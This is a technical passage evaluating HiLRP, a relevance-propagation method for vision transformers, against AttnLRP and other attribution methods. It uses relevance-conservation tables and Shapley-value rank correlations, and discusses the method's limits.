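Nishankar and colleagues propose two replacements in *HiLRP*: checking whether relevance adds up to the class score, and checking whether a map agrees with Shapley values. For the first, they used 100 images to compare their method with AttnLRP on transformers for which AttnLRP lacks a complete set of rules. Where a rule was missing, the software used plain gradients. The table gives the total pixel relevance divided by the class score, so 1 would be exact conservation.

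| Network | AttnLRP, relevance kept | AttnLRP, pointing game | HiLRP, relevance kept | HiLRP, pointing game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The zero sums are an example of the layer-normalization problem in a real network. Positive and negative scores can cancel, so a map that sums to zero can still have its highest pixel on the object. That is why the AttnLRP maps did well in the pointing game even though their scores no longer added up to the class score. Someone who checked only localization on these networks would miss this failure.

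*HiLRP* avoids the exact zeros by sorting each operation in a network into one of four types and applying one rule per type. The types are weighted sums, products of two input-dependent quantities, normalizations, and rearrangements that move numbers without combining them. In principle, this covers any transformer built from those operations. The conservation results leave out MobileViT, which has other operations.

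The method's own maps still fall far short of conserving the class score at the pixels, with 87% of it missing on EfficientViT-B1. The researchers attribute the loss mainly to the γ-rule in the first layers and claim exact conservation only for the steps between patches. They acknowledge that the relevance sum on EfficientViT-B2 depends on γ, whose value their theory does not determine. Readers cannot use most of these maps to say that a region accounts for a given share of the class score, such as a third.

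The second check is more useful for comparing baselines because KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values. The researchers divided 50 images into segments and estimated each segment's Shapley value from 64 random orders. They computed the rank correlation between those values and each attribution map.

| Network | Saliency | SmoothGrad | HiLRP | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-T | 0.214 | 0.312 | 0.528 | 0.515 |
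| PVT-v2 | 0.137 | 0.260 | 0.531 | 0.449 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.240 | 0.321 | 0.417 | 0.077 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.06. Maps from this form of LRP agreed with the Shapley values roughly two to four times as well as saliency maps did. This is unsurprising, since LRP and Shapley values both divide up a score. Grad-CAM matched *HiLRP* on Swin-T and, within the margin of error, on PVT-v2, but not on EfficientViT.

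The highest correlation is only 0.53, so LRP is not an adequate substitute for KernelSHAP on these networks, even though it takes less compute. Sampling error in the Shapley values probably lowers the correlation somewhat, and a different choice of segments or reference input could also change it. The test is best treated as a measure of how similar two explanations are, because a map that disagrees with one set of Shapley values may still correctly describe how the network responds to other changes in the image.
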